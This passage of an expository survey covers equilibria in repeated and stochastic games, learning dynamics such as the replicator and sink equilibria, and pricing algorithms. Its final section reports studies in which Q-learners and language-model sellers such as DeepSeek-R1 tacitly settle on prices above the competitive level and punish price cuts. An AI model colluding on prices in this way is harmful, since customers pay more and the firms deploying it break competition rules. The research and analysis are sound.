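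Solan and Vieille's condition concerns the combinations of moves that keep the game going. Suppose four agents share a vault that opens only if at least two of them turn their keys at the same stage. The game continues if no agent or only one turns a key. These combinations form a connected group, because you can get from any of them to any other by changing one agent's move at a time. A group is "rectangular" if it contains every combination of the individual moves that appear in it. This group isn't rectangular, because it contains each agent's key-turn separately but not all four together. Solan and Vieille prove that an equilibrium payoff exists if no connected group is rectangular. Their theorem doesn't cover games like the one with A, B and C, where the game continues only if everybody waits, because that single combination is a rectangular group.

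The vault is easier to analyse because agents can monitor one another. If two agents each turn their key with probability 1/100 at each stage, the vault opens after about 10,000 stages on average. By then each has turned its key about 100 times, so the others can check whether it is doing its share and punish it if it isn't. When a single agent can end the game, its first attempt ends it, so the others have no record to check. Solan and Vieille leave open what happens if some final payoffs are negative, or if there are several states that play can leave.

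It is easier to prove that an equilibrium exists if the agents receive signals from outside. In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light sends signals, and no agent gains by ignoring its own. Neyman considers a stronger form, in which a mediator can send each agent a private recommendation at every stage, and notes that every finite stochastic game has a long-run equilibrium of this type. The mediator's recommendations can also change gradually as the agents' time preferences change. Neyman proves less for ordinary equilibria, which have no mediator. If a uniform equilibrium payoff exists, finitely many sets of strategies can cover all possible time preferences to within a given margin, but the strategies may change abruptly from one set to the next.

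There is also a general result for games without a changing state. *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) considers payoffs that stay the same if any finite number of stages are changed, such as the limit average, or winning if a program prints infinitely often. It proves that for any margin, there are strategies from which no agent can gain more than that margin by deviating. Each agent must have finitely many moves, but the number of agents may be infinite.

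This doesn't settle the question for stochastic games, because one early move can change everything that follows. The condition on payoffs is also needed. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2021) cites an example by Mark Voorneveld in which early stages affect payoffs and no such approximate equilibrium exists for small margins. With finitely many agents, the same proof technique still gives an equilibrium with a mediator.

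### What no algorithm can decide

A game can have an equilibrium but none in which a particular agent does well. Brice studies the constrained existence problem, which is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which each agent's payoff falls within a given acceptable range for that agent. One example is whether Eve can get a higher payoff than Adam in equilibrium.

The answer depends heavily on the scoring rule. Brice proves that the problem is NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria in parity and mean-payoff games on graphs, so a computer can solve it, but probably not quickly on large graphs.

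In an energy game, each agent needs to keep its running total from falling below zero. Brice proves that no algorithm can solve the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria in all such games. A search will eventually find a suitable equilibrium if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

For discounted sums, by contrast, an algorithm can eventually confirm that no suitable equilibrium exists, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if one exists. Such an algorithm would also solve the target discounted-sum problem, which has been open for years and asks whether some infinite sequence made from two given numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a third given number.

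The problem is harder when agents can randomise. If they want to maximise their expected payoffs, it is undecidable even in games that give payoffs only at the end. It becomes decidable if each agent judges a strategy only by either the worst or the best payoff that has a positive chance of occurring. Brice shows that this version is NP-complete, and solvable in polynomial time when all the agents use the best payoff. Judging by the worst payoff is a reasonable model for the operator of a dam that must never flood, and judging by the best is a reasonable model for a hacker who can try again without penalty.

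### Agents that infer each other's strategies

Kang proves that independent agents reach an equilibrium under certain assumptions, which are meant to describe language models that reason before acting. This result is not obvious if many equilibria exist and finding a particular one may be impossible.

Each agent starts with a list of strategies the other might be using and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities after every stage. To choose its own behaviour, it draws one strategy from the list according to the current probabilities and plays a best response to it over the whole future. Kang prefers this to exact maximisation because language models choose partly at random. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the expected loss from relying on one draw is at most the chance that two independent draws differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%,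 the expected loss is at most 0.18, and if it gives them 99% and 1%, the expected loss is at most 0.02.

Kang proves that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which the rest of the play always resembles an approximate equilibrium. This resemblance is measured mostly over the near future, since differences that first appear more than ten stages ahead count for less than 0.001. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will approach.

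The theorem assumes that the agents see all moves, which is realistic in many online settings. A more restrictive assumption is that at least one agent could openly commit to a single move and still get its minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because an agent that commits to defection still gets its minmax payoff of 1. Matching heads and tails doesn't, because an agent that commits to one side always loses to an opponent who knows the move, while random play wins half the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover some of the simplest games between opposed agents.

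The most demanding assumption is that each agent's finite list contains the strategy the other is using, or at least that the agent gives that strategy a positive probability from the start. Kang points out that an opponent that learns still has a single fixed strategy, since its way of learning determines its response to every history. But the list must then include that whole way of learning. If both agents learn like this, each list must include a strategy that depends on the other list. In the experiments, the lists contain simple rules, and one unexpected move eliminates a wrong rule. Eliminating rules identifies the opponent only if its behaviour matches one of those on the list.

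Kang tested three procedures in five games, including a prisoner's dilemma, by pairing copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B. The first procedure chose moves directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. The second predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that. The third drew a strategy from the list, then used software to simulate possible replies and pick the best. Every run lasted at least 200 stages, after which play continued with probability 0.75. The table gives the share of moves in stages 190 to 200 that fitted each description, over 20 runs per game.

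| Moves that fitted | Direct choice | Predicting the next move | Inferring a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the recognised equilibria | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative plan | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same plan, with payoffs unknown at first | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The top row is a weak test because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as success in the prisoner's dilemma. The tests of the cooperative plan are more informative, and their results agree with another of Kang's theorems, that agents which look only one move ahead approach an equilibrium of the single stage, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. However, the prompt described the cooperative plan and told the models to expect the opponent to follow it. Kang presents this as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable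 beliefs. It shows that inferring strategies and simulating replies can keep two copies of a model on an equilibrium that the experimenter chose.

### Agents that simulate one another

A threat can also be effective without repetition. Kovarik and colleagues consider two AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma, then play it only once.

A single simulation doesn't get the agents to cooperate, because agents that have watched it know that they are in the real world, where their moves can no longer influence anyone. The solution is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability δ and otherwise makes the agents act immediately. The agents at the deepest level move first, those above them see the result and move next, and the real agents move last. Only the real agents' moves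 count, but an agent can't tell whether it is real.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − δ. If it is real, defecting gives it 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect, so the real payoff will be 1. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 5(1 − δ) + δ, the same as for grim trigger, so cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

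Kovarik and colleagues prove that this match holds for any single-stage game, with recursive simulation giving every set of strategies the same expected payoffs as endless repetition with discount factor δ. The folk theorem therefore carries over, including its unfair equilibria. For instance, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect recursive simulation to make everyone better off in practice, because agents would agree to use it only if they expected to gain. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where the alternative is mutual defection, that condition excludes none of the points inside the folk theorem's region. Even the equilibrium in which Eve gets 4 and Adam gets 1.5 leaves both better off than mutual defection.

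If agents know the maximum number of simulations the device will run, backward induction applies again. For example, if the maximum is three, agents that have seen three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that have seen two then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and neither do agents that have seen fewer.

The equivalence also requires that agents can't distinguish simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is achievable in simple settings. For example, two donors might each give a trusted third party a program whose only input is a list of earlier simulated donations and whose output is an amount to donate. The program can't tell from the list whether the donation is real. If the agents instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing copy of the banks' systems.

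## Mathematics and simulation of agents that never stop learning

When a game has many equilibria, the payoffs alone don't determine which one the agents will reach, or whether they will reach any. Researchers can instead specify how the agents learn and treat the resulting behaviour as the outcome. The agents shift towards moves that yield high payoffs, without having to guess each other's strategies or plan for the distant future, and they may keep shifting forever.

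### The replicator dynamic

The most studied model of this kind is the replicator dynamic. It comes from biology, where it describes how the shares of competing types in a population change. For a learning agent, the shares are the probabilities with which it chooses its moves. Let x_s be the probability of move s, u_s the expected payoff of s against the other agents' current behaviour, and ū the agent's average payoff over all its moves. Then

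dx_s/dt = x_s(u_s − ū)

A move that does better than the agent's average becomes more likely, at a rate proportional to its advantage, and a move that does worse becomes less likely.

Computer programs learn in separate steps, and a standard rule for them is multiplicative weights. After each stage, the program multiplies the probability x_s of each move s by e^(ηu_s), where η is a small step size, and then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. When η is tiny, this changes x_s to about x_s + ηx_s(u_s − ū), so a long series of steps follows the replicator equation. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, call multiplicative weights arguably the most widely studied algorithm for learning from a stream of results.

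### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose Eve and Adam play rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses each move with probability 1/3. If both start with the same probabilities, they keep the same probabilities forever, so one set of equations describes them both. Call the probabilities r, p and s. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its expected payoff is s − p. Two identical agents earn 0 on average, which gives

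dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The three growth rates, s − p, r − s and p − r, add up to 0, so the product of the three probabilities never changes. At the equilibrium this product is 1/27. If the agents start by choosing rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, the product stays at 1/32, so they circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it. Paper does well against so much rock, so its probability rises to 1/2, followed by the probability of scissors and then that of rock again. Each probability swings between about 0.19 and 0.5 forever.

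The time averages nevertheless approach 1/3. Rock's growth rate is s − p, so the change in the logarithm of r over any period equals s − p added up over that period. But r stays between 0.19 and 0.5, so its logarithm never changes by more than 1, however long the period. The average of s − p therefore approaches 0, so paper and scissors have the same long-run average. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

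If Eve and Adam start with different probabilities, their path may never repeat exactly. But Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that from almost every starting point, the path returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Their theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which all moves have positive probability. It also covers a family of learning rules that includes the replicator, and the two agents may use different rules from that family.

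With multiplicative weights and a fixed step size η, the agents spiral outwards instead of returning to their starting probabilities. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the total that the program divides by is slightly above 1 unless all three moves have the same expected payoff. Dividing by it therefore shrinks the product of the probabilities a little at each step, by about 0.05% at the first step if η is 0.1. Eventually, each agent is almost certain to choose one particular move most of the time.

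### What an average can hide

Average play can therefore converge even when behaviour does not. Eve and Adam have not learned the equilibrium, although an observer who records only long-run frequencies would see 1/3 for each move and might conclude that they had. While Eve is choosing rock half the time, an opponent can earn 1/4 of a point per stage by playing paper, which would be impossible at the equilibrium. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* reports experiments in which people's behaviour also cycled while their average play was fairly close to the equilibrium.

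The average payoff is enough to show who gains from an endless zero-sum game. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of these games, the average payoff under the replicator dynamic approaches the equilibrium payoff. Predicting what the agents will be doing at a given time, or whether they will ever settle down, requires studying the behaviour itself.

When agents' interests partly agree, how often each agent takes each action over time may not determine the payoffs. Suppose two drivers both keep left on odd days and right on even days, so they never collide. If they tossed coins instead, each would still keep left half the time, but they would choose opposite sides on half the days on average.

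Guarantees about learning rules usually concern regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing the single move that was best in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that low regret doesn't determine how agents behave in the long run, since agents that settle, cycle or behave chaotically can all have equally low regret.

### Whether a better rule could always reach equilibrium

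One might hope that some other learning rule would reach an equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that this is impossible under a demanding definition of convergence. Their example is this game, in which the first number is Eve's payoff:

| | Adam: left | Adam: centre | Adam: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eve: top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
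| **Eve: middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Eve: bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: top-left, top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre and bottom-left. For each pair of neighbours in this list, one agent is indifferent between the two cells, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The last cell connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

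The theorem covers every rule in which the agents' next probabilities depend continuously on their current ones and agents at an equilibrium stay there. Such a rule counts as convergent only if some quantity, like height, always falls while the agents are away from equilibrium and is constant around the ring. No such rule is convergent in the game above. A convergent rule would gradually shrink the whole set of possible strategies into a thin band around the ring. This would create a hole in a set that has none, which no continuous process of this kind can do.

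The popular summary that in some games no dynamic leads every starting point to the equilibria is true only in this sense. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule, picking one equilibrium and heading straight for it, gets every starting point to an equilibrium in every game. In the ring game, this rule fails the stricter test because agents that start right next to a different equilibrium leave it and cross to the chosen one. Tiny disturbances could then push them back along the ring, where the agents don't move on their own, and they would cross again.

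The example also depends on exact ties between payoffs. In games without such ties, a rule that moves agents straight toward an equilibrium also passes the stricter test. The impossibility result still holds after small changes to all 18 payoffs if agents only aim to come close to equilibrium, but the proof must then assume that they also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance. Agents that keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take extremely long.

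Moving straight to an equilibrium hardly counts as learning, because the agents must know where it is before they start, and nobody has an efficient general method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that no rule whose steps can be computed quickly converges to equilibrium in every game, unless equilibria are easy to compute. The conjecture is closer to what people usually mean when they say that learning doesn't lead to equilibrium, but it remains unproved.

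### Returning with the help of small nudges

Chain recurrence, which the mathematician Charles Conley introduced in the 1970s, gives a more general description of where learning leads. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with occasional nudges, however small each nudge is required to be. This includes states that never change and states that the system later returns to exactly. Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), explain the idea using rounding errors. Suppose Alice computes the system's path on her computer, and Bob controls the rounding. If her starting point is chain recurrent, Bob can convince her that she is on a cycle, however much precision she uses.

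Conley proved that every system of this kind ends up among its chain recurrent states. These states form groups, and the system can get from any state in a group to any other with small nudges along the way. In rock-paper-scissors, all pairs of strategies belong to a single group, because small nudges can move the agents from one circle to the next, inwards or outwards. But if two agents only want to choose the same side of the road, both keeping left and both keeping right are separate groups.

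### Reading the outcome from preferences

These groups can be very hard to compute, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested approximating them with the preference graph. Each node is a combination of definite moves, one per agent. An arrow leads from one combination to another if only one agent's move differs and that agent does at least as well in the second. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that all have paths to one another, with no arrows leading out of the set. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only sink equilibrium is mutual defection.

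For a less obvious example, change the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors so that a win pays 2, a loss 1 and a tie 0. Both agents now want to avoid ties above all. Starting from a combination in which Eve loses, the arrows are:

| Eve, Adam | Who gains by switching | Next combination |
|---|---|---|
| rock, paper | Eve | scissors, paper |
| scissors, paper | Adam | scissors, rock |
| scissors, rock | Eve | paper, rock |
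| paper, rock | Adam | paper, scissors |
| paper, scissors | Eve | rock, scissors |
| rock, scissors | Adam | rock, paper |

Each of these combinations has exactly one outgoing arrow, which leads to the next row, and the last row leads back to the first. Arrows lead from the three ties into this cycle but never back, because a loser would rather lose than tie. The six combinations are therefore the only sink equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a loser gains by moving to a tie, so arrows connect all nine combinations and the sink equilibrium includes all of them.

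The modified game has the same preference graph as Shapley's 1964 game. Replicator learners that start near the six-cycle approach it and stay near each combination of moves for longer and longer. One can calculate the length of each spell by tracking what each move would have earned so far. In the long run, each spell lasts twice the length of the previous one, plus the lengths of the two before that, so each is about 2.55 times as long as the last.

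Eve wins during one spell and Adam during the next. Together they earn 3 points per stage, compared with 2 at the equilibrium, where both choose at random, so both gain from not reaching it. But each agent's running average score keeps swinging between about 1.28 and 1.72, so whoever picks the cut-off can decide which agent is ahead, as in the contest with doubling blocks. The average frequency of each move doesn't settle either. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed that in Shapley's game, these averages keep cycling around a polygon.

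### Limit behaviour as the meaning of a game

Papadimitriou and Piliouras attributed such results to a flaw in the equilibrium concept, whereas game theorists had mostly blamed the learning rules. They proposed that the "meaning" of a game is the stable limit behaviour of learning. When two agents want to choose the same side of the road, each choosing by coin toss is an equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance leads learners away from it, so on this view it isn't an outcome. When one agent wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, their strategies cycle forever, and every state they can pass through counts as an outcome.

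The proposal would be especially useful if the preference graph were enough to find these outcomes. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can find all the sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. An attractor here is a set of behaviours that nearby behaviour moves into and then stays in, though people also use the word more loosely for themes that conversations between language models drift towards. Researchers later conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one.

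Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, refuted this conjecture, giving among other examples a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. The match can fail because each arrow changes only one agent's move, whereas learning agents all adjust at once. Suppose that at some combination inside a sink equilibrium, Eve and Adam would each gain by switching alone, and either switch leads to another combination inside it. The combination in which both have switched may still lie outside, with no arrow leading to it from the sink equilibrium. If Eve and Adam both become more likely to switch, that outside combination also becomes more likely, and they can drift away from the sink equilibrium altogether.

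Preferences are enough in some important cases. In their February 2026 paper on limit cycles, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a sink equilibrium that is a single cycle, like the one in the table, is always an attractor, regardless of the size of the payoffs. They also found an efficient test for whether learners can stably follow any other given cycle. Some cycles pass this test but are not attractors, because they draw in many starting points where every move has positive probability but not all nearby states where some moves have zero probability.

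In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (August 2026), Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos extended the analysis to the wider family of learning rules. They proved that if a set is stable, no agent can strictly gain by switching from a combination of definite moves inside the set to one outside it. The converse holds if the set consists of every combination the agents can form when each is restricted to a given list of moves. In a game without ties, such a set is stable exactly when no arrow leads out of it.

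For sets of other shapes, the converse can fail. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game in which three agents have two moves each, and no arrow leads out of a set of seven of the eight combinations. Yet agents that start close to mixtures of those seven can drift away, because at one such mixture the third agent gains by switching towards the excluded combination before the other two have changed their moves. Abbadi and colleagues also present four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff, but learning leads to different outcomes. They note that this matters to designers who turn a ranking of results into numerical rewards, since rewards with the same ranking can produce very different long-run behaviour.

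They therefore propose a test that uses the payoffs themselves. For any combination inside the set and any combination outside it, the test adds up what each agent would gain or lose by switching alone from its move in the inside combination to its move in the outside one. If no arrow leads out of the set and this sum is never positive, the set attracts replicator learners. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, rock-paper is inside the six-cycle and the tie scissors-scissors is outside it. Eve would gain 1 by switching alone to scissors, and Adam would lose 1, so the sum is 0. The sum is negative for the other two ties. By symmetry, the same holds for the rest of the cycle, so the six-cycle passes the test.

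### Dependence on the starting point and the learning rule

An obvious objection to the proposal is that it makes the outcome depend on where the agents start. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, two replicator learners that start with identical probabilities approach the equilibrium and earn 1 point each per stage. If their probabilities differ even slightly near the equilibrium, the difference grows and drives them away from it.

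Defenders of the proposal reply that the meaning of a game is a rule that turns probabilities for the starting points into probabilities for the outcomes. Hakim and colleagues compute these outcome probabilities with a simplified model in which agents switch one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their gains. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. From a mismatch, one agent can gain 3 by switching to A and the other 1 by switching to B, so both end up at A with probability 3/4. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, the overall probability of ending at A is 5/8. This makes the question well defined, but the starting probabilities still have to come from outside the payoff table.

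The dependence on the learning rule is harder to remove. Papadimitriou and Piliouras concede that an agent that can predict how the others learn has a reason to depart from its own rule. They reply that departing is itself a new learning rule, and they hope that a large class of rules will lead to the same outcomes. Some results support this hope. For example, Biggar and Papadimitriou showed in 2026 that the stable cycles are the same under the replicator dynamic and the best-response dynamic, in which agents always move towards their best reply.

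Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample to any general claim of this kind. The replicator circles the equilibrium, and multiplicative weights with a fixed step size spirals away from it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists several other rules that converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, including "optimistic" ones, which also use the previous stage's payoffs to anticipate the next. The sink equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors contains all nine combinations, so it is the same whether play circles, spirals away or converges. It is more informative in games where it excludes some combinations, such as the ties in the modified version. Even there, the theorems apply only to particular learning rules. Q-learning programs that set prices, for example, follow a different rule that includes random experiments.

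## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Price competition is the best-studied open-ended interaction among programs that companies use. Online sellers, hotels and petrol stations let software change their prices, with no fixed endpoint. Economists want to know whether these programs end up charging more than competition would allow. The answer depends partly on how researchers define where prices end up, and they have used several measures that can give different results.

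### The pricing game

In the standard model, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. At every stage they choose their prices simultaneously, then see each other's price and their own profit. If one charges p and the other charges r, the first sells

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1]

units, where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. A price cut therefore wins some of the rival's customers, but never all of them.

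Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.47, is the equilibrium of a single stage and earns each seller about 0.22. The monopoly price, 1.92, maximises joint profit and earns each about 0.34. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller is tempted to undercut the other. If one charges the monopoly price, the other can earn 0.41 by charging 1.66, which leaves the first with 0.20. But the folk theorem also applies. If any price cut leads to the competitive price forever, the monopoly price is an equilibrium outcome when δ is at least about 0.39, and simulations typically set δ to 0.95.

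Many studies summarise a market with a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

### How a Q-learning agent updates

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and each price a it could charge there. The number estimates the discounted total profit that would follow. In the pricing game, the situation is usually the pair of prices from the previous stage. After charging a in situation s, the agent earns a profit π, arrives in a new situation s′ and changes one entry of the table:

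Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is the highest entry for the new situation, over all prices a′. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.34 and the highest entry for the new situation is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 5.7), or about 5.16. The agent normally charges the price with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking a price at random.

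A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment finds the best policy under fairly mild conditions. When two Q-learners interact, each one's environment keeps changing because it includes the other learner. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that there is then no guarantee that the agents' policies will stop changing, or that the agents will be in equilibrium if they do.

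In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the agents' prices did settle, usually somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Calvano and colleagues emphasize these punishments because high prices alone may only mean that the agents have learned badly. They cite earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which agents with no memory, which could not punish, restricted output even more than agents that could.

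### The price at which learning stops

In most of these studies, exploration fades over time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes the stopping rule that Calvano and colleagues used, which treats learning as complete when each agent's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive stages. From then on, each agent follows a fixed rule with finite memory, so prices stay constant or repeat in a cycle, and the study records that pattern as the outcome.

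Phasing out exploration makes the outcome well defined, but may also cause it. Agents that no longer experiment cannot discover that another price would be more profitable, and some economists argue that the apparent punishments arise in the same way. A firm whose customers and rivals keep changing also has good reason never to stop exploring.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) keep both the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε constant. The agents therefore never stop switching strategies, so they measure the fraction of time the agents spend on cooperative ones. To simplify the analysis, they replace the pricing game with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent remembers only the previous stage, which gives each agent 16 possible strategies and makes 256 pairs.

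Each of three strategies can form an equilibrium when both agents use it: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both agents made the same move at the previous stage and defects otherwise, so after one agent defects, both defect at the next stage and then cooperate again. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared in the simulations. Under constant exploration, one agent soon defects by accident, and two grim-trigger agents then find it hard to return to cooperation.

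The contest is therefore mainly between two strategies, always defecting and win-stay, lose-shift. Agents leave an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two entries in a table, making the wrong move look better. This is most likely where the gap between the entries is smallest. Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will dominate if the smallest gap under cooperation is larger than the smallest under permanent defection.

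Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. If exploration is very rare, an agent facing a permanent defector loses P − S by cooperating. An agent in a win-stay, lose-shift pair that defects gains T − R at once and loses R − P one stage later, so its gap is δ(R − P) − (T − R). Setting the two gaps equal gives a threshold of (T + P − R − S)/(R − P) for δ. With exploration it becomes

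δ* = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

For payoffs T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.54 when ε is 0.1 and 0.71 when ε is 0.2, so more experimentation makes cooperation harder to sustain. For payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is above 1. Defecting against win-stay, lose-shift then gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points one stage later, so an agent that discounts future payoffs at all benefits from defecting. Defection should therefore dominate however patient the agents are, although grim trigger can in theory sustain cooperation from δ = 1/2.

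Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million stages for each. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the agents would spend less than half their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would spend at least half of it in mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, the agents spend much of their time in neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation, with one exploiting the other and each taking the exploiter's role about equally often.

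The theory behind the measure is incomplete. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that certain pairs of strategies recur forever if the learning rate is small enough, but they only conjecture that the fractions of time converge to limits that don't depend on the starting point. For every setting in the main simulations, the proof needs a learning rate below about 0.0004. The simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so the support for the conjecture at those rates comes from the simulations themselves. Meylahn and Schäfer also left out values of δ above 0.85, the range most pricing studies use, because at high values many runs still reflected their starting points after 200 million stages.

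### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose two learners that keep exploring alternate between 2,000 stages of cooperation and 18,000 stages of defection, so they cooperate 10% of the time. If exploration fades out during a cooperative spell, a study that measures the outcome after learning stops will report permanent cooperation. The share of runs that end this way depends on both how quickly exploration fades and how long each spell lasts.

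Short runs can also understate how much learners cooperate. If learners need a billion stages to find cooperation but then keep it for a trillion, they cooperate for nearly all of the endless play, yet almost no run of a million stages will show it. For customers, the fraction of time spent cooperating is usually the more relevant measure, since the harm depends on how long they pay the high price.

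Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study pricing programs that always reach the competitive price, whatever their learning rates. If the outcome is defined as the price where learning stops, every such market is competitive. But a firm choosing its software may also care about the profits it earns before then, which depend on how fast the programs learn. In one example, switching from the high price to the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival charges the high price and 2 if its rival charges the low price. If one program lowers its price faster, the other has a stronger incentive to do the same, and the profitable period ends sooner. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that many games of this kind have an equilibrium in which both firms slow their programs'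 learning, which prolongs the high prices. If undercutting a high price gains more than matching a low one, each firm always prefers to learn faster.

Researchers can also assess the outcome by testing how the programs respond to a price change. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulates two Q-learners that update their prices at random times, then forces a price cut at the end of each run and records the reaction. It finds more collusion when the programs update at the same moment more often. Models in which all sellers update simultaneously may therefore overstate collusion in markets where sellers don't.

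### Language models as sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put language models into the same market. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set its patience, δ, in the prompt, at 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that considers only the current stage. The models received data from up to 100 past stages but not the demand formula. A run counted as converged and stopped once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 stages in a row. Runs that did not converge stopped at stage 1,000. They ran each condition ten times.

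| Sellers | Average stages until convergence | Average price | Above 1.47 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 195.1 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient models | 159.0 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 140.8 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one sees the rival's prices | 151.2 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | never | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and Q-learner that keeps learning | never | 1.58 | 8% |

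Convergence here means only that the prices agree. The two impatient models converged sooner than the patient pair, but at the competitive price. Since the rule requires 100 stages of agreement, the patient models' prices had come together after about 95 stages on average. Each run ended as soon as it met this criterion, so nobody knows how long the agreement would have lasted.

In the 20 runs that paired a model with a Q-learner, the two did not converge on a price within 1,000 stages. Keppo and colleagues conclude that this pairing disrupts collusion entirely, but the runs don't establish that prices became competitive. When the Q-learner kept learning, the final price was 8% above the competitive price, slightly higher than for one of the pairs that converged. For runs that never converged, the reported price is the lower of the two prices at the last stage, so it isn't directly comparable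 with the others.

The measured effect of adding sellers also depends on the benchmark price. With more patient models in the market, the average price was 2.00 for three sellers, 1.63 for four and 1.51 for five, though prices never converged with five. Keppo and colleagues compare all three averages with 1.47 and report increases of 36%, 11% and 3%. But the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31, which makes the increases about 46%, 23% and 15%. Going from three sellers to five still weakens collusion, but considerably less than it appears to from the published percentages.

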